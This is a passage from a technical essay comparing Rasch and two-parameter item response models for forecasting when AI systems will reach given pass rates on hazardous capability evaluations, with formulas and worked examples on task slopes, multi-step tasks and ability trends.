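# Equal or separate task slopes: Rasch and two-parameter models in forecasts of when AI systems cross capability thresholds

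## The two models and the forecast they serve

Test designers use item response theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from a record of who answered which question correctly. Since the 2010s, researchers have applied it to AI by treating an AI system (a language model, or an agent that runs on one) as the test-taker and a task as the question, and placing both on one scale. Once systems released over several years share a scale, a forecaster can extend the trend in ability to estimate when a future system will pass a task that today's systems fail.

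The Rasch model and the two-parameter model are versions of the theory that differ in their task slopes, or how sharply the chance of success on a task rises with ability. Every task has the same slope in the Rasch model, while the two-parameter model has a separate slope for each task. This difference directly affects the forecast date for a task that nearly every current system fails.

The forecasts concern hazardous tasks, which test whether an AI system could do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands. In a cyber evaluation, the system may have to find and exploit a software flaw or move through a simulated company network. In a biology evaluation, it may have to explain why a laboratory procedure failed. Passing such a task shows capability, but many safety benchmarks instead reward safe behavior. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues,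 2026) fits the two-parameter model to eight benchmarks and counts the safe response as correct. For a harmful request, the safe response is generally a refusal. A system that declines such requests therefore ranks high on the scale, but its position doesn't show whether it could have complied competently.

### Why forecasters convert the pass rate

Suppose evaluators give an AI system ten attempts at a hard task and it fails them all. A year later, a better system also fails all ten. The measured success rate is 0% both times, so a trend line through the results is flat, even though the older system may have had a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt and the newer one 0.5%.

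Tasks that are too easy also hide differences between systems, because every system scores near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives an example of each problem. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes a benchmark on which the top two or three systems score around 95% from one on which most systems score above 90%, and considers only the latter obsolete. That standard is fair for ranking the whole field, but a forecaster of hazardous tasks follows the best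 systems, and a benchmark stops measuring their progress once they reach its maximum score.

Compression at both ends also distorts comparisons between tasks. *CurveShift* (2026) groups tasks by how long they take a human and notes that yearly gains are small for groups near the floor or ceiling and large for groups of medium difficulty. As ability rises, harder tasks move into the middle range, so steady growth in a single ability can look like progress shifting to harder tasks.

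Forecasters get round this in three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to all the systems and tasks together, which yields an ability for each system and a difficulty for each task.
2. Plot the abilities of the best systems against their release dates and extend the line.
3. Put a future ability back into the model's formula and read off the predicted pass rate on the task of interest.

Ho and colleagues took the first two steps using whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, with data on 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks. The best systems gained about 0.55 units of ability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). If that trend continues, the best systems will reach around 4.4 units in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They mention predictions for individual benchmarks only in a footnote, where they caution that ability may have more than one dimension.

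The growth rate, g, is the yearly gain in ability. The crossing date is when the predicted pass rate on a task or set of tasks reaches a stated level, such as 50% or 80%. Slopes affect both the ability estimates and how much a gain in ability raises the predicted pass rate on a given task.

### Log-odds, ability and difficulty

The data form a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each task. Each cell holds a pass or a fail, or the share of several attempts that succeeded. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a table of 1,348 systems by 5,761 short reasoning questions. Tables for long agent tasks have far fewer columns. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, uses about 230 tasks, and each system typically attempts each task eight times.

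Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, points out that evaluators can estimate an AI system's pass rate on a single task by repeating the task, if the system has no memory of earlier attempts. They can't do this with people, who remember the question. Eight attempts are still too few to detect a low pass rate reliably. A system with a true pass rate of 5% fails all eight about two times in three.

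The conversion uses log-odds, which for a pass rate p are ln(p/(1−p)). A pass rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% about 1.39 and 5% about −2.94. The scale has no upper or lower limit. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is too small to detect in ten attempts, but it is a gain of 1.61 in log-odds, and the same gain would raise a 50% pass rate to 83%.

An observed success rate of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the table can't be converted cell by cell. The fit instead pools the results, estimating each system's ability from the tasks it sometimes passes and each task's difficulty from the systems that sometimes pass it. This assumes that a single number, the ability θ, summarises each system. It also assumes local independence, which means that once θ is known, success on one task carries no further information about success on another.

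With i as the label of a task, the two models are:

**Rasch model (1PL):** P = σ(a(θ − bᵢ)), with one slope a for all tasks

**Two-parameter model (2PL):** P = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), with a slope aᵢ for each task

Here P is the predicted pass rate, and σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. For each task, the log-odds of passing are a straight line in ability, a(θ − b). The line crosses zero where θ equals b, so the difficulty b is the ability at which a system passes the task half the time. The slope a is how much the log-odds rise for each unit of ability. Psychometricians call it discrimination, because a task with a steep slope separates systems just below its difficulty from systems just above.

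The straight line becomes an S-shaped curve when plotted as a pass rate. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* gives the curve's steepness at the difficulty b as 0.25a, where a is the task's slope. At a 50% pass rate, a task with a slope of 1 is therefore gaining 25 percentage points per unit of ability, and a task with a slope of 2 is gaining at twice that rate. Both curves flatten away from the middle. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) note in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that as the slope grows without limit, the curve approaches a step, with certain failure below the difficulty and certain success above it.

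Many textbooks write the Rasch model without a, or with a = 1. It is the same model, because the unit of ability is arbitrary. As van der Linden explains, predicted pass rates stay the same if the analyst adds a constant to every ability and difficulty, or multiplies every slope by a constant and divides every ability and difficulty by that constant. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by convention, and Ho and colleagues do so by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. One has to know this choice to interpret a slope of 2 or a growth rate of 0.55. The choice does not affect the ratio between two tasks' slopes, or the product of slope and growth rate, which is the yearly increase in the log-odds of passing a task.

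### Parallel lines and crossing lines

The log-odds lines of any two tasks are parallel under the Rasch model but can cross under the two-parameter model. In a made-up example of the effect on pass rates, task A has a difficulty of 1 and task B a difficulty of 2 throughout, and only the slopes change.

| Ability θ | A, equal slopes (a = 1) | B, equal slopes (a = 1) | A, own slope (a = 0.5) | B, own slope (a = 2) |
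|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 73% | 88% |

With equal slopes, the log-odds of passing task B are exactly one lower than those of passing task A at every ability. With separate slopes, the gap is larger at low abilities but closes at an ability of about 2.33, where both pass rates are 66%, and B is the easier task above that. Which of two tasks is harder may therefore depend on the ability at which they are compared. Difficulty b orders tasks by the ability at which they reach a 50% pass rate, but a forecaster who cares about 80% can get the reverse order, because B reaches 80% at an ability of 2.69 and A only at 3.77.

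If all slopes are positive, both models predict that the more able AI system does better on every task, as Luo and colleagues observe of the two-parameter model. In log-odds, the gap between two systems on a task is the difference between their abilities multiplied by the task's slope. With equal slopes, the gap is the same on every task, so a comparison of two systems does not depend on which tasks the evaluators chose, a property known as specific objectivity. With separate slopes, a one-unit difference in ability produces a gap of 0.5 in log-odds on task A and 2 on task B.

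Stanford AIMS Lab concludes from this that only the Rasch model, if it fits, yields a scale on which distances have a meaning independent of the task, and that the two-parameter model has equal units only by convention. This is a problem for forecasts that extend a straight line through abilities, because they treat equal distances as equal progress. The chapter also includes the reply that an ability scale which fits the data is good enough for ranking and selection. That reply does not fully cover forecasting, which requires more than ranking. But forcing equal slopes on tasks whose slopes plainly differ does not make the distances meaningful either.

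The two models can also give different ability estimates from the same results. Under the Rasch model, when systems have attempted the same tasks, the number of passes contains all the information in the data about each system's ability, so systems with equal counts receive equal estimates. The two-parameter model weights each pass by the task's slope, so two systems with the same count can receive different estimates if one of them passed tasks with steeper slopes.

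The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, in a book on intelligence and attainment tests. Allan Birnbaum's 1968 work is usually cited for the two-parameter logistic model. However, van der Linden traces the model's parameter structure to Frederic Lord, who in 1952 used a normal curve instead of the logistic, and credits Birnbaum with the three-parameter model, which adds a minimum success probability to account for lucky guesses. In a long-running disagreement, Rasch's followers require tasks to have equal slopes and discard those that don't, while other psychometricians estimate the slopes and keep the tasks. Discarding tasks is awkward for a forecaster who needs a crossing date for one particular hazardous task.

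### Slopes on tasks, on systems and on benchmarks

The Rasch and two-parameter models differ in whether tasks have equal or separate slopes. Two of the best-known measures of AI progress also have slopes, but those slopes are not properties of individual tasks.

METR's time horizon method fits a separate slope, β, to each AI system. It predicts the system's pass rate on a task as P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the original paper on the method, describes it as related to item response theory, with human time as a proxy for difficulty. A large β means that the system's pass rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. β does not capture differences between tasks of the same length, because the formula gives them the same predicted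 pass rate.

In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) calls its fit a "two-parameter logistic model". The term is accurate, since each curve has the two parameters h and β, but it can be confusing because both belong to the AI system, while a psychometrician would expect two parameters per task. In the psychometric model, systems rank in the same order on every task, though which tasks are harder can differ from one system to another. METR's formula makes longer tasks harder for every system but allows the ranking of systems to change with task length, so one system can lead on short tasks and trail on long ones.

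If every system had the same β, METR's formula would be a Rasch model with difficulties fixed in advance at ln t. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) fits a similar model, with one slope for all systems, but does not require a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty. After rescaling, the resulting estimates, which the paper calls "Rasch abilities", are almost identical to METR's published estimates. They match them more closely than the time horizons from the same fit do. METR's trend may therefore be tracking something like a Rasch ability, despite the separate slopes in its formula.

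Epoch's index assigns a slope to a whole benchmark. The formula of Ho and colleagues has the same form as the two-parameter model, but it predicts a system's score across all the tasks in a benchmark, and they interpret the slope as reflecting how widely those tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary widely, the benchmark's slope can be shallow even when each task's slope is steep. Suppose a benchmark has five tasks, each with a slope of 2, at difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. A system with an ability of 0 scores 50% on it, and a system with an ability of 1 scores 60%. That one-unit increase in ability raises the log-odds of the benchmark score by about 0.4, but raises the log-odds of success on each task by 2. A forecaster who used the benchmark's slope for a single hard task in it would therefore predict that the task's log-odds improve at a fifth of their true rate.

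## How a task's slope sets its predicted crossing date

Under both models, the log-odds of passing a task are a(θ − b), which is linear in ability θ. If the ability of the best systems rises at a constant rate, the log-odds are also linear in time, and a forecaster can calculate the crossing date by hand.

### The date formula

Let θ₀ be the ability of today's best system and g the growth rate, so that the best system t years from now has an ability of θ₀ + gt. On a task with slope a and difficulty b, that future system's log-odds of passing are

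a(θ₀ + gt − b) = a(θ₀ − b) + a·g·t

The term a(θ₀ − b) is the log-odds for today's best system, or logit p₀, where p₀ is today's pass rate. Setting the whole expression equal to logit p, for the pass rate p that the forecaster cares about, and solving for t gives the wait:

**t = (logit p − logit p₀) / (a·g)**

The numerator is the increase in log-odds still needed, and the denominator is the increase per year. Going from 5% to 50% success takes an increase of 2.94, and going from 5% to 80% takes 4.33, so requiring 80% instead of 50% makes the predicted wait about 47% longer.

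The formula assumes that ability grows linearly over time. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), who fit the two-parameter model to AI agent tasks in *BRIDGE*, defend this assumption by noting that ability is on a logarithmic scale, so it rises by a constant amount each year if capability multiplies by a constant factor. This argument is weak because nobody has a separate measure of capability to check it against. Ho and colleagues provide better, empirical support. They use no dates in their fit, yet the abilities of the best systems still rise roughly in a line. They also find that growth may have sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method falsely detected a change in 38% of simulated series that had none.

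If ability doesn't grow at a steady rate, the forecaster can first calculate the ability gain needed, (logit p − logit p₀)/a, and then find the date when a projected ability curve reaches that gain. The gain needed is the same whatever path ability takes.

### Only the product of slope and growth rate is identified

The data can't determine a and g separately because the unit of ability is arbitrary. If the analyst divides every ability and difficulty by a positive number s and multiplies every slope by s, the growth rate is also divided by s, and the product stays the same because (s·a)(g/s) = a·g.

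The results can therefore show how many log-odds a task gains per year, but not how much of that gain comes from the task's slope and how much from the systems' improvement. Changing the units also leaves today's log-odds, a(θ₀ − b), the same. The date formula uses only these two quantities, so the predicted date doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

Published papers use different scales for ability and slope, which matters when a forecaster borrows their numbers. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, reports ability at ten points per logit. Growth of ten points a year with a slope of 0.1 on that scale gives the same dates as growth of one logit a year with a slope of 1 on the logit scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies the slope by 1.702, an old convention that brings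 the logistic curve close to the normal curve, so a reported slope of 1 means 1.702 log-odds per unit of ability. With g = 1, the wait from 5% to 50% on a task with that slope is 1.73 years, but a forecaster who missed the constant would calculate 2.94.

The Rasch model makes a·g the same for every task. This strong assumption makes the model convenient for forecasting, because one can measure the speed on tasks that systems sometimes pass and apply it to a task that they always fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* plots predicted pass rates on a log-odds scale against release date, with one curve for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. In its baseline fit, which uses one slope for all tasks, the seven curves are copies of each other shifted up or down. Moving from one AI system to the next adds as many log-odds on the 16-hour tasks as on the 15-second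 ones.

Under the two-parameter model, the log-odds of passing a task rise at a rate proportional to the task's slope. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes differed by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight benchmarks. If hazardous tasks varied as much, two tasks with the same pass rate today could reach 50% at very different times, one after a year and the other after ten. The factor of ten is only a rough guide for capability forecasts, though, because those benchmarks mostly reward safe behavior and part of the spread is estimation noise.

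### If the data fix today's pass rate

How much the slope changes the predicted crossing date depends on what the forecaster holds constant while changing it. Suppose that ability grows by one unit a year, and that evaluators have run today's best system on a task often enough to be sure it passes 5% of the time.

| Slope a | Wait to 10% | Wait to 50% | Wait to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 years | 5.89 years | 8.66 years |
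| 1 | 0.75 years | 2.94 years | 4.33 years |
| 2 | 0.37 years | 1.47 years | 2.17 years |

Doubling a task's slope halves the predicted time to reach any given threshold. On a graph of log-odds against time, the three lines start at the same point today and spread apart, so their predicted dates differ more at higher thresholds. With a slope of 0.5, the task reaches 10% about a year later than with a slope of 2, and it reaches 80% six and a half years later.

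The slope also changes the task's implied difficulty. Because ability grows by one unit a year (g = 1), the number of years until a 50% pass rate equals the gap between the best current system's ability and the task's difficulty. With the same 5% pass rate today, that gap could be 1.47 or 5.89 units, depending on the slope.

An error in the growth rate has the same effect as a proportional error in the slope, but growth rates are often much better known. Ho and colleagues estimate growth of 0.55 units a year. At that rate, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 1 would take 5.4 years to rise from 5% to 50%, or between 4.4 and 6.5 years across their confidence interval for growth. The same rise would take 2.7 years with a slope of 2 and 10.7 years with a slope of 0.5.

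### If the data fix the difficulty

Suppose instead that the forecaster knows the task's difficulty, and that it lies two units above today's best system. It is then easier to write the formula as

**t = (b − θ₀)/g + logit p/(a·g)**

At a pass rate of 50%, logit p is zero, so the predicted crossing date doesn't depend on the slope. With g = 1, the best systems reach 50% in two years. The slope only affects how quickly the pass rate rises before and after that date.

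| Slope a | Pass rate today | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 2.39 years ago | in 2 years | in 4.77 years |
| 1 | 12% | 0.20 years ago | in 2 years | in 3.39 years |
| 2 | 1.8% | in 0.90 years | in 2 years | in 2.69 years |

A steeper slope makes the 10% date later and the 80% date earlier. The 10% date can be the important one for a hazardous task, because an attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, a system that passes 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty tries. If the difficulty is right but the assumed slope is too shallow, the predicted 10% date will be too early and the predicted 80% date too late.

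The main forecast in *BRIDGE* is of this kind. Liu and colleagues take the best system in each two-month window, find the difficulty that equals its ability and convert it into human working time. They don't need slopes for this because they forecast the task length at which the pass rate is 50%, but they do need them to forecast the length at which it is 80%.

### Tasks that nearly every system fails

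The two tables can't both describe the same evidence, and for these tasks the evidence is usually closer to a fixed pass rate. If a task's difficulty is above the best system's ability, no system passes it half the time, so evaluators have seen only the bottom of the curve, below the 50% point that defines the difficulty.

For example, three AI systems with abilities of 0, 1 and 2, known from other tasks, might each attempt a hard task ten times, with one pass among the thirty attempts. If the analyst fixes the slope, the best-fitting difficulty is the one at which the model predicts exactly one pass in total.

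| Pinned slope | Fitted difficulty | Best system's predicted pass rate | Wait to 50% (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.89 | 5.0% | 5.9 years |
| 1 | 4.66 | 6.5% | 2.7 years |
| 2 | 3.18 | 8.6% | 1.2 years |

The fitted difficulty moves by almost five units as the slope changes, but the best system's predicted pass rate stays between 5% and 9%. The predicted crossing dates are therefore close to those for a fixed pass rate. They are slightly more spread out because some of the attempts came from weaker systems, so the fitted line pivots around a point a little below today's best ability, and a steeper slope also raises the estimate of today's pass rate.

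When no system has passed a task, the data set only an upper limit on its pass rate. Eight failures in eight attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any pass rate up to 31%. Without a prior, the fit also gives no finite difficulty, because a higher difficulty always matches the data better. Liu and colleagues met this problem with Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and analyzed only the challenges that at least one system had solved. This makes sense for estimating human working times, but it removes the tasks that a forecaster of hazards most wants to date. Ho and colleagues keep their hardest benchmarks and warn that the estimated difficulties of these benchmarks are probably too high, because most of the scores come from the flat part of the curve. Treating such an overestimate as fixed would make the predicted 50% date too late at every slope.

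A forecaster can justify holding a task's difficulty fixed if they estimate it from something other than the task's own results, most obviously the time people need to complete it. On METR's tasks, Liu and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with fitted difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty went with a 2.26-fold increase in time. By that conversion, a task that takes people five times as long as those at today's 50% mark is about two units harder. But individual tasks scatter around the line, and the line may not hold at all lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and it warns that tasks longer than those in the current set could also depart from the line.

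A task's pass rate and an outside estimate of its difficulty together imply a slope. If the best system passes 5% of the time on a task two units above its ability, the slope is 2.94/2, or 1.47. If that is far from the slopes of comparable tasks, the pass rate, the difficulty estimate, or both are suspect. I would trust a measured pass rate over a difficulty inferred from human time, provided the rate is based on more than a few passes.

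The way results are recorded can also affect the forecast. Liu and colleagues combine repeated attempts into a single outcome, which counts as a success if at least half of the attempts passed. A system that passes two attempts in eight then looks the same as one that passes none, so the data lose the low pass rates that a forecast could start from. The rule also steepens the curve. With eight independent attempts, a slope of 1 for the pass rate per attempt becomes a slope of about 2.4 for the combined outcome near the 50% mark. Using this steeper slope with a pass rate per attempt in the date formula would make the predicted wait too short.

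### The order in which tasks cross

Under the Rasch model, if one task reaches 50% before another, it also reaches 10% and 80% first, by the same number of years each time. That number is the difference in difficulty divided by the growth rate.

Separate slopes remove this guarantee. In a made-up example, an exploit task has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3, and a laboratory task has a slope of 0.7 and a difficulty of 2. Today's best system has an ability of 0, and ability grows by one unit a year.

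| | Pass rate today | Reaches 50% | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit task (a = 2, b = 3) | 0.25% | in 3.00 years | in 3.69 years |
| Laboratory task (a = 0.7, b = 2) | 20% | in 2.00 years | in 3.98 years |

The laboratory task reaches a 50% pass rate a year before the exploit task, but the exploit task reaches 80% first. The curves cross at about 75%, so the order depends on whether the threshold is above or below that rate.

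Equal slopes would give a very different forecast from the same pass rates. With a slope of 1 for both tasks, the laboratory task would reach 50% in 1.4 years and the exploit task in 6 years. The exploit task would reach every threshold 4.6 years after the laboratory task, including 80%, which it actually reaches first. Evaluators who saw a system pass the laboratory task once in five attempts and fail the exploit task hundreds of times would find this forecast plausible.

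*FrontierCS 2* estimates a difficulty for each task but does not rank individual tasks by it, because the estimates are too uncertain. If slopes differ, more data on difficulty would still not determine the ranking.

For a set of tasks, it is safer to calculate each task's pass rate at each date and then average the pass rates than to put the tasks' average slope and difficulty into the date formula. The formula assumes a logistic curve, and the average of several logistic curves isn't itself logistic. The average pass rate on the exploit and laboratory tasks reaches 50% after 2.74 years and 80% after 3.77. Using their average slope (1.35) and average difficulty (2.5) in the formula would give 2.50 and 3.53 years, about three months early in both cases.

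### How slopes change the ability trend

The abilities and their growth rate, taken as given so far, are in practice estimated in the same fit as the slopes. The choice of model can therefore also change the predicted date by changing these estimates.

Write yᵢ = 1 if a system passes task i and 0 if it fails. The log-likelihood of the system's results, which the fit maximizes, is

Σ yᵢaᵢ(θ − bᵢ) − Σ ln(1 + e^(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

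The second sum is the same whichever tasks the system passed. In the first, the results affect the estimate of θ only through Σ aᵢyᵢ, the total of the slopes of the tasks passed. If all slopes are equal, this total is the number of passes multiplied by a constant, so equal numbers of passes give equal Rasch abilities. The fitted ability is the one at which the predicted total, weighted or unweighted, equals the observed total.

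Consider two systems that each attempt the same forty tasks. All have a difficulty of 0, but twenty have a slope of 0.5 and twenty a slope of 2. Each system passes twenty tasks:

| | Shallow tasks passed | Steep tasks passed | Total | Rasch ability | Two-parameter ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Newer system | 8 | 12 | 20 | 0 | +0.14 |

*Microstate Response Model* (2026), a paper on test theory, gives a formula that puts weighted scores back on the scale of an ordinary count. The formula divides each system's slope total by the total for all the tasks, then multiplies the result by the number of tasks. The older system's 20 passes become 17.6 and the newer system's become 22.4. With equal slopes, the formula returns the ordinary count.

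If the newer system came out a year after the older one, the Rasch model shows no growth between them, so no task they currently fail would ever cross. The two-parameter model shows growth of 0.28 units a year. At that rate, a task with a slope of 2 would go from a 5% to a 50% success rate in about five years, and a task with a slope of 0.5 would take about twenty-one.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should say which theory of capability they are assuming, because equal accuracy can produce different ability estimates. Both columns of abilities in the table depend on an assumption about slopes. A plain count assumes that every task is equally informative. Weighting tasks by slope is more efficient if the slopes are right, but if they are wrong, it gives undue influence to the tasks assigned large slopes.

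A real trend is fitted to many systems, so differences like this partly cancel out. They affect the growth rate only if newer systems do systematically better or worse on the steep tasks than their total scores would predict.

The choice of model can also change the shape of the trend. Suppose that harder tasks tend to have steeper slopes and that ability on the two-parameter scale rises in a straight line. As the best systems move from easy tasks to hard ones, their log-odds of success rise faster. The Rasch model converts log-odds to ability at a single rate, so the same progress appears to accelerate on its scale. If two forecasters each use a different model and extend a straight line through their ability estimates, they are making different assumptions about the future, even if both lines fit the past reasonably well.

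A fair comparison of the two models refits each one in full and extends its own ability trend, because keeping one trend and swapping only the slopes would miss part of the difference. That shortcut is usually harmless for a single hazardous task among a few hundred others, since one task has little influence on the estimated abilities. The forecaster can then vary that task's slope in the date formula without changing the growth rate.

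## Judging beforehand whether equal slopes suit the tasks

Analysts often give agent tasks equal slopes by default. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks for AI agents, fits the Rasch model to the results of eleven agents on 250 tasks. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts pass rates of 77% for the strongest group of agents and 42% for the weakest, a gap of about 1.5 in log-odds. It applies the same log-odds gap to all 250 tasks, including the 66 on which the strongest agent's predicted pass rate is below 50%.

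*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also fits agent tasks with equal slopes, and reports an AUC of 0.937. The fitted model therefore gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted pass rate than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it is weak evidence that the slopes are equal. An analyst can learn more from how the tasks are built and graded, which is known before any model is fitted.

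### Tasks made of many steps

An attack on a company network may require an agent to find a way in, steal a password, reach a second machine and copy a file from it. The agent fails the task if it fails any of these steps.

Suppose a task has ten such steps, all equally difficult, each following a Rasch curve with a slope of 1, and independent once ability is known. If q is the pass rate on each step, the pass rate on the task is P = q¹⁰, and the log-odds of passing the task rise by 10(1 − q)/(1 − P) per unit of ability.

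| Pass rate on the task | Pass rate on each step | Rise in log-odds per unit of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 4.99 |
| 5% | 74% | 2.72 |
| 50% | 93% | 1.34 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.05 |

Small gains on the steps multiply into a large gain on the task. If the pass rate on each of ten steps rises by a twentieth of its value, the pass rate on the task rises by 63%. The effect fades as the pass rates on the steps approach 100%, because they can't rise much further.

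The task therefore has no single slope, and both of the obvious forecasts fail. With ability growing by one unit a year (g = 1), the waits from a 5% pass rate are:

| Forecast | Wait to 50% | Wait to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| True curve of the ten-step task | 1.58 years | 2.74 years |
| Equal slopes (a = 1) | 2.94 years | 4.33 years |
| Extending the slope measured at 5% | 1.08 years | 1.59 years |

The equal-slope forecast is too late because it leaves out the steepening, while the two-parameter forecast is too early because it projects that the steepening will continue. This second error is likely on a hazardous task, since nearly all the data come from the bottom of the curve.

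An exact count of the steps is rarely necessary. At a 5% pass rate, a task's log-odds of success rise 1.6 times as fast as a single step's if the task has two steps, 2.0 times with three and 3.0 times with thirty, and no number of steps takes this above 3.15. Going from one step to three therefore changes the slope more than going from ten to a hundred.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a very simple version of this mechanism explains agents' results on METR's research-engineering tasks. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Its pass rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. He thinks the good fit suggests that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them means failing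 the task, but he cautions that other sets of tasks may behave differently.

If ability is the logarithm of the half-life, every task in Ord's model has the same curve, shifted toward higher ability for longer tasks. This supports the Rasch assumption that tasks share a slope at any given pass rate, but the Rasch model also assumes a logistic curve, and Ord's isn't logistic. A forecaster who matched the height and slope of a logistic curve to Ord's at a 50% pass rate would overestimate the wait from 5% to 50% by about 45%.

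Psychometricians have a model for such tasks, Samejima's logistic positive exponent model, which raises the logistic curve to a power. *Flexible Bayesian modelling in dichotomous item response theory* (2019) describes it. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) interprets the power as the number of "cognitive steps" in a task, and a power of 1 gives the two-parameter model. *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items* uses the model for questions that count as correct only if the test-taker judges every option shown correctly. The model can capture changes in both difficulty and slope with fewer parameters than the two-parameter model. If a task's design gives a believable number of steps, a forecaster could set the power to that number and estimate only the difficulty.

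*Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026) warns that forcing a symmetric curve onto these tasks can also distort the ability scale. Bolt (2021), in *Item Complexity*, connects this problem to school tests on which pupils' gains appear to slow from grade to grade. The ten-step task shows how that could happen. Its log-odds of success rise quickly while systems are learning to pass it and slowly once they usually do, so steady progress would look like a slowdown on a logistic scale.

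Some tasks have the opposite structure. If a program contains ten flaws and the agent needs to exploit only one, the agent fails the task only when all ten routes fail. If the routes are independent and each has a slope of 1, the task's log-odds of success rise 1.02 times as fast as one route's when the task's pass rate is 5%, and 2.3 times as fast when it is 90%. The pass rate takes 2.64 years to rise from 5% to 50%, so the equal-slope forecast of 2.94 years is only slightly late.

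### When the steps depend on each other

If an agent either understands the whole job at the start or misunderstands it and fails every step, ten steps behave like one and the extra steepness disappears. If the steps succeed or fail together in three blocks, the task behaves like a three-step task. If one step is much harder than the rest and the other nine almost always succeed, the task takes on the slope of the hard step.

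*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether success on one subtask is independent of success on the others. It gave 19 AI systems workflows in which an agent makes a series of calls to a simulated web service, both as separate subtasks and as chains of up to 20 of them. Multiplying the subtask pass rates predicted the pass rate for chains of two almost exactly, at about 84%. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4%, but the actual pass rate was 74.4%.

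They suggest two causes. The first is real dependence between steps, since a system that copes with the early parts of a workflow tends to cope with the later ones. The second is that the grading covers only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depends on. An agent could therefore pass a 20-subtask chain without completing 20 separate pieces of work, and efficient runs made a median of 14 calls. An analyst should count the steps that the grader requires, which may be far fewer than the task description lists.

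By a rough calculation, a chain of about seven independent steps would have produced the observed 74.4%. At a 5% pass rate, the log-odds of passing such a chain would still rise 2.6 times as fast as those of a single step. The failure of independence in this test therefore doesn't support equal slopes.

The same data provide more direct evidence against steepening. If chains had steeper slopes, the gap in log-odds between strong and weak systems would be wider on chains than on single subtasks. Wan and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 on single subtasks and 1.2 on the longest chains. Leaving out two workflows whose longest chains no system passed raises the second figure to about 1.9, still no wider. However, this is a weak test at such high pass rates, since even 20 independent steps would steepen the curve by only about 15% at a 74% pass rate. On the remaining long chains, 77% of failed runs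 had done the work correctly but delivered an unacceptable final answer. Two workflows accounted for nearly all of these failures, so those chains may in effect have had one hard step.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses a related model for real work tasks, in which an AI system succeeds if it completes enough critical actions before its first fatal mistake. Success falls more steeply with task length in domains whose long tasks are more tightly coupled. This slope is measured against length, like the β in METR's formula. A better system shifts the whole curve, so coupling makes long tasks harder without giving them a steeper slope in ability.

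Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that chaining steepens the curve for METR's longer tasks. He treats each long task as a series of the short software actions that make up the easiest quarter of METR's set. As evidence, he cites an oddity in METR's fit. Editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it failed lowers its estimated time horizon by about 25%. He attributes this to fitting a single logistic curve to short tasks with a shallow slope and long tasks with a steep one. In his account, once the short tasks are all passes, the curve fits the long tasks more closely and falls through 50% at a shorter task length. This explanation is plausible, but careless slips or grading errors on the short tasks could cause the same oddity.

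### Guessing, lenient graders and mixed difficulty

Other features make a task look shallower than it is. A system that knows nothing will still answer a four-option question correctly about 25% of the time. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, give the usual remedy, the three-parameter model, which adds a floor c:

P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

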